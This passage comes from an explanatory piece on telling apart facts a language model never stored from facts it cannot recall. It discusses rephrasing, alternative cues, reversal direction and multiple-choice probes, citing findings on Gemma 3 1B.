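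That proportion is probably too high for a single question, because the recall test was strict and the encoding test was lenient. It would also be very different for Gemma 3 1B, which had not encoded most of the facts, so its failures usually do mean that the fact is missing or badly blurred.

Rephrasing a question may not help much. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Wording can matter more for facts a model has seen in only a few forms, as in some of the finetuning experiments.

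Changing the cue is more informative. A tester can start the question from the other entity, use another name for the same person, supply the text that comes before the answer, or let the model reason before answering. Multiple-choice questions can also bring out a stored fact, although a right answer doesn't show that the model links the two entities in both directions.

If all of these fail, and the model does no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, the fact is probably missing or stored too imprecisely to use. Retrieval or further training on the fact would most likely fix this. If the model fails only when asked in one direction, letting it reason before it answers may be enough, but a developer who wants a quick answer in that direction will probably have to train the model on the fact in that order.
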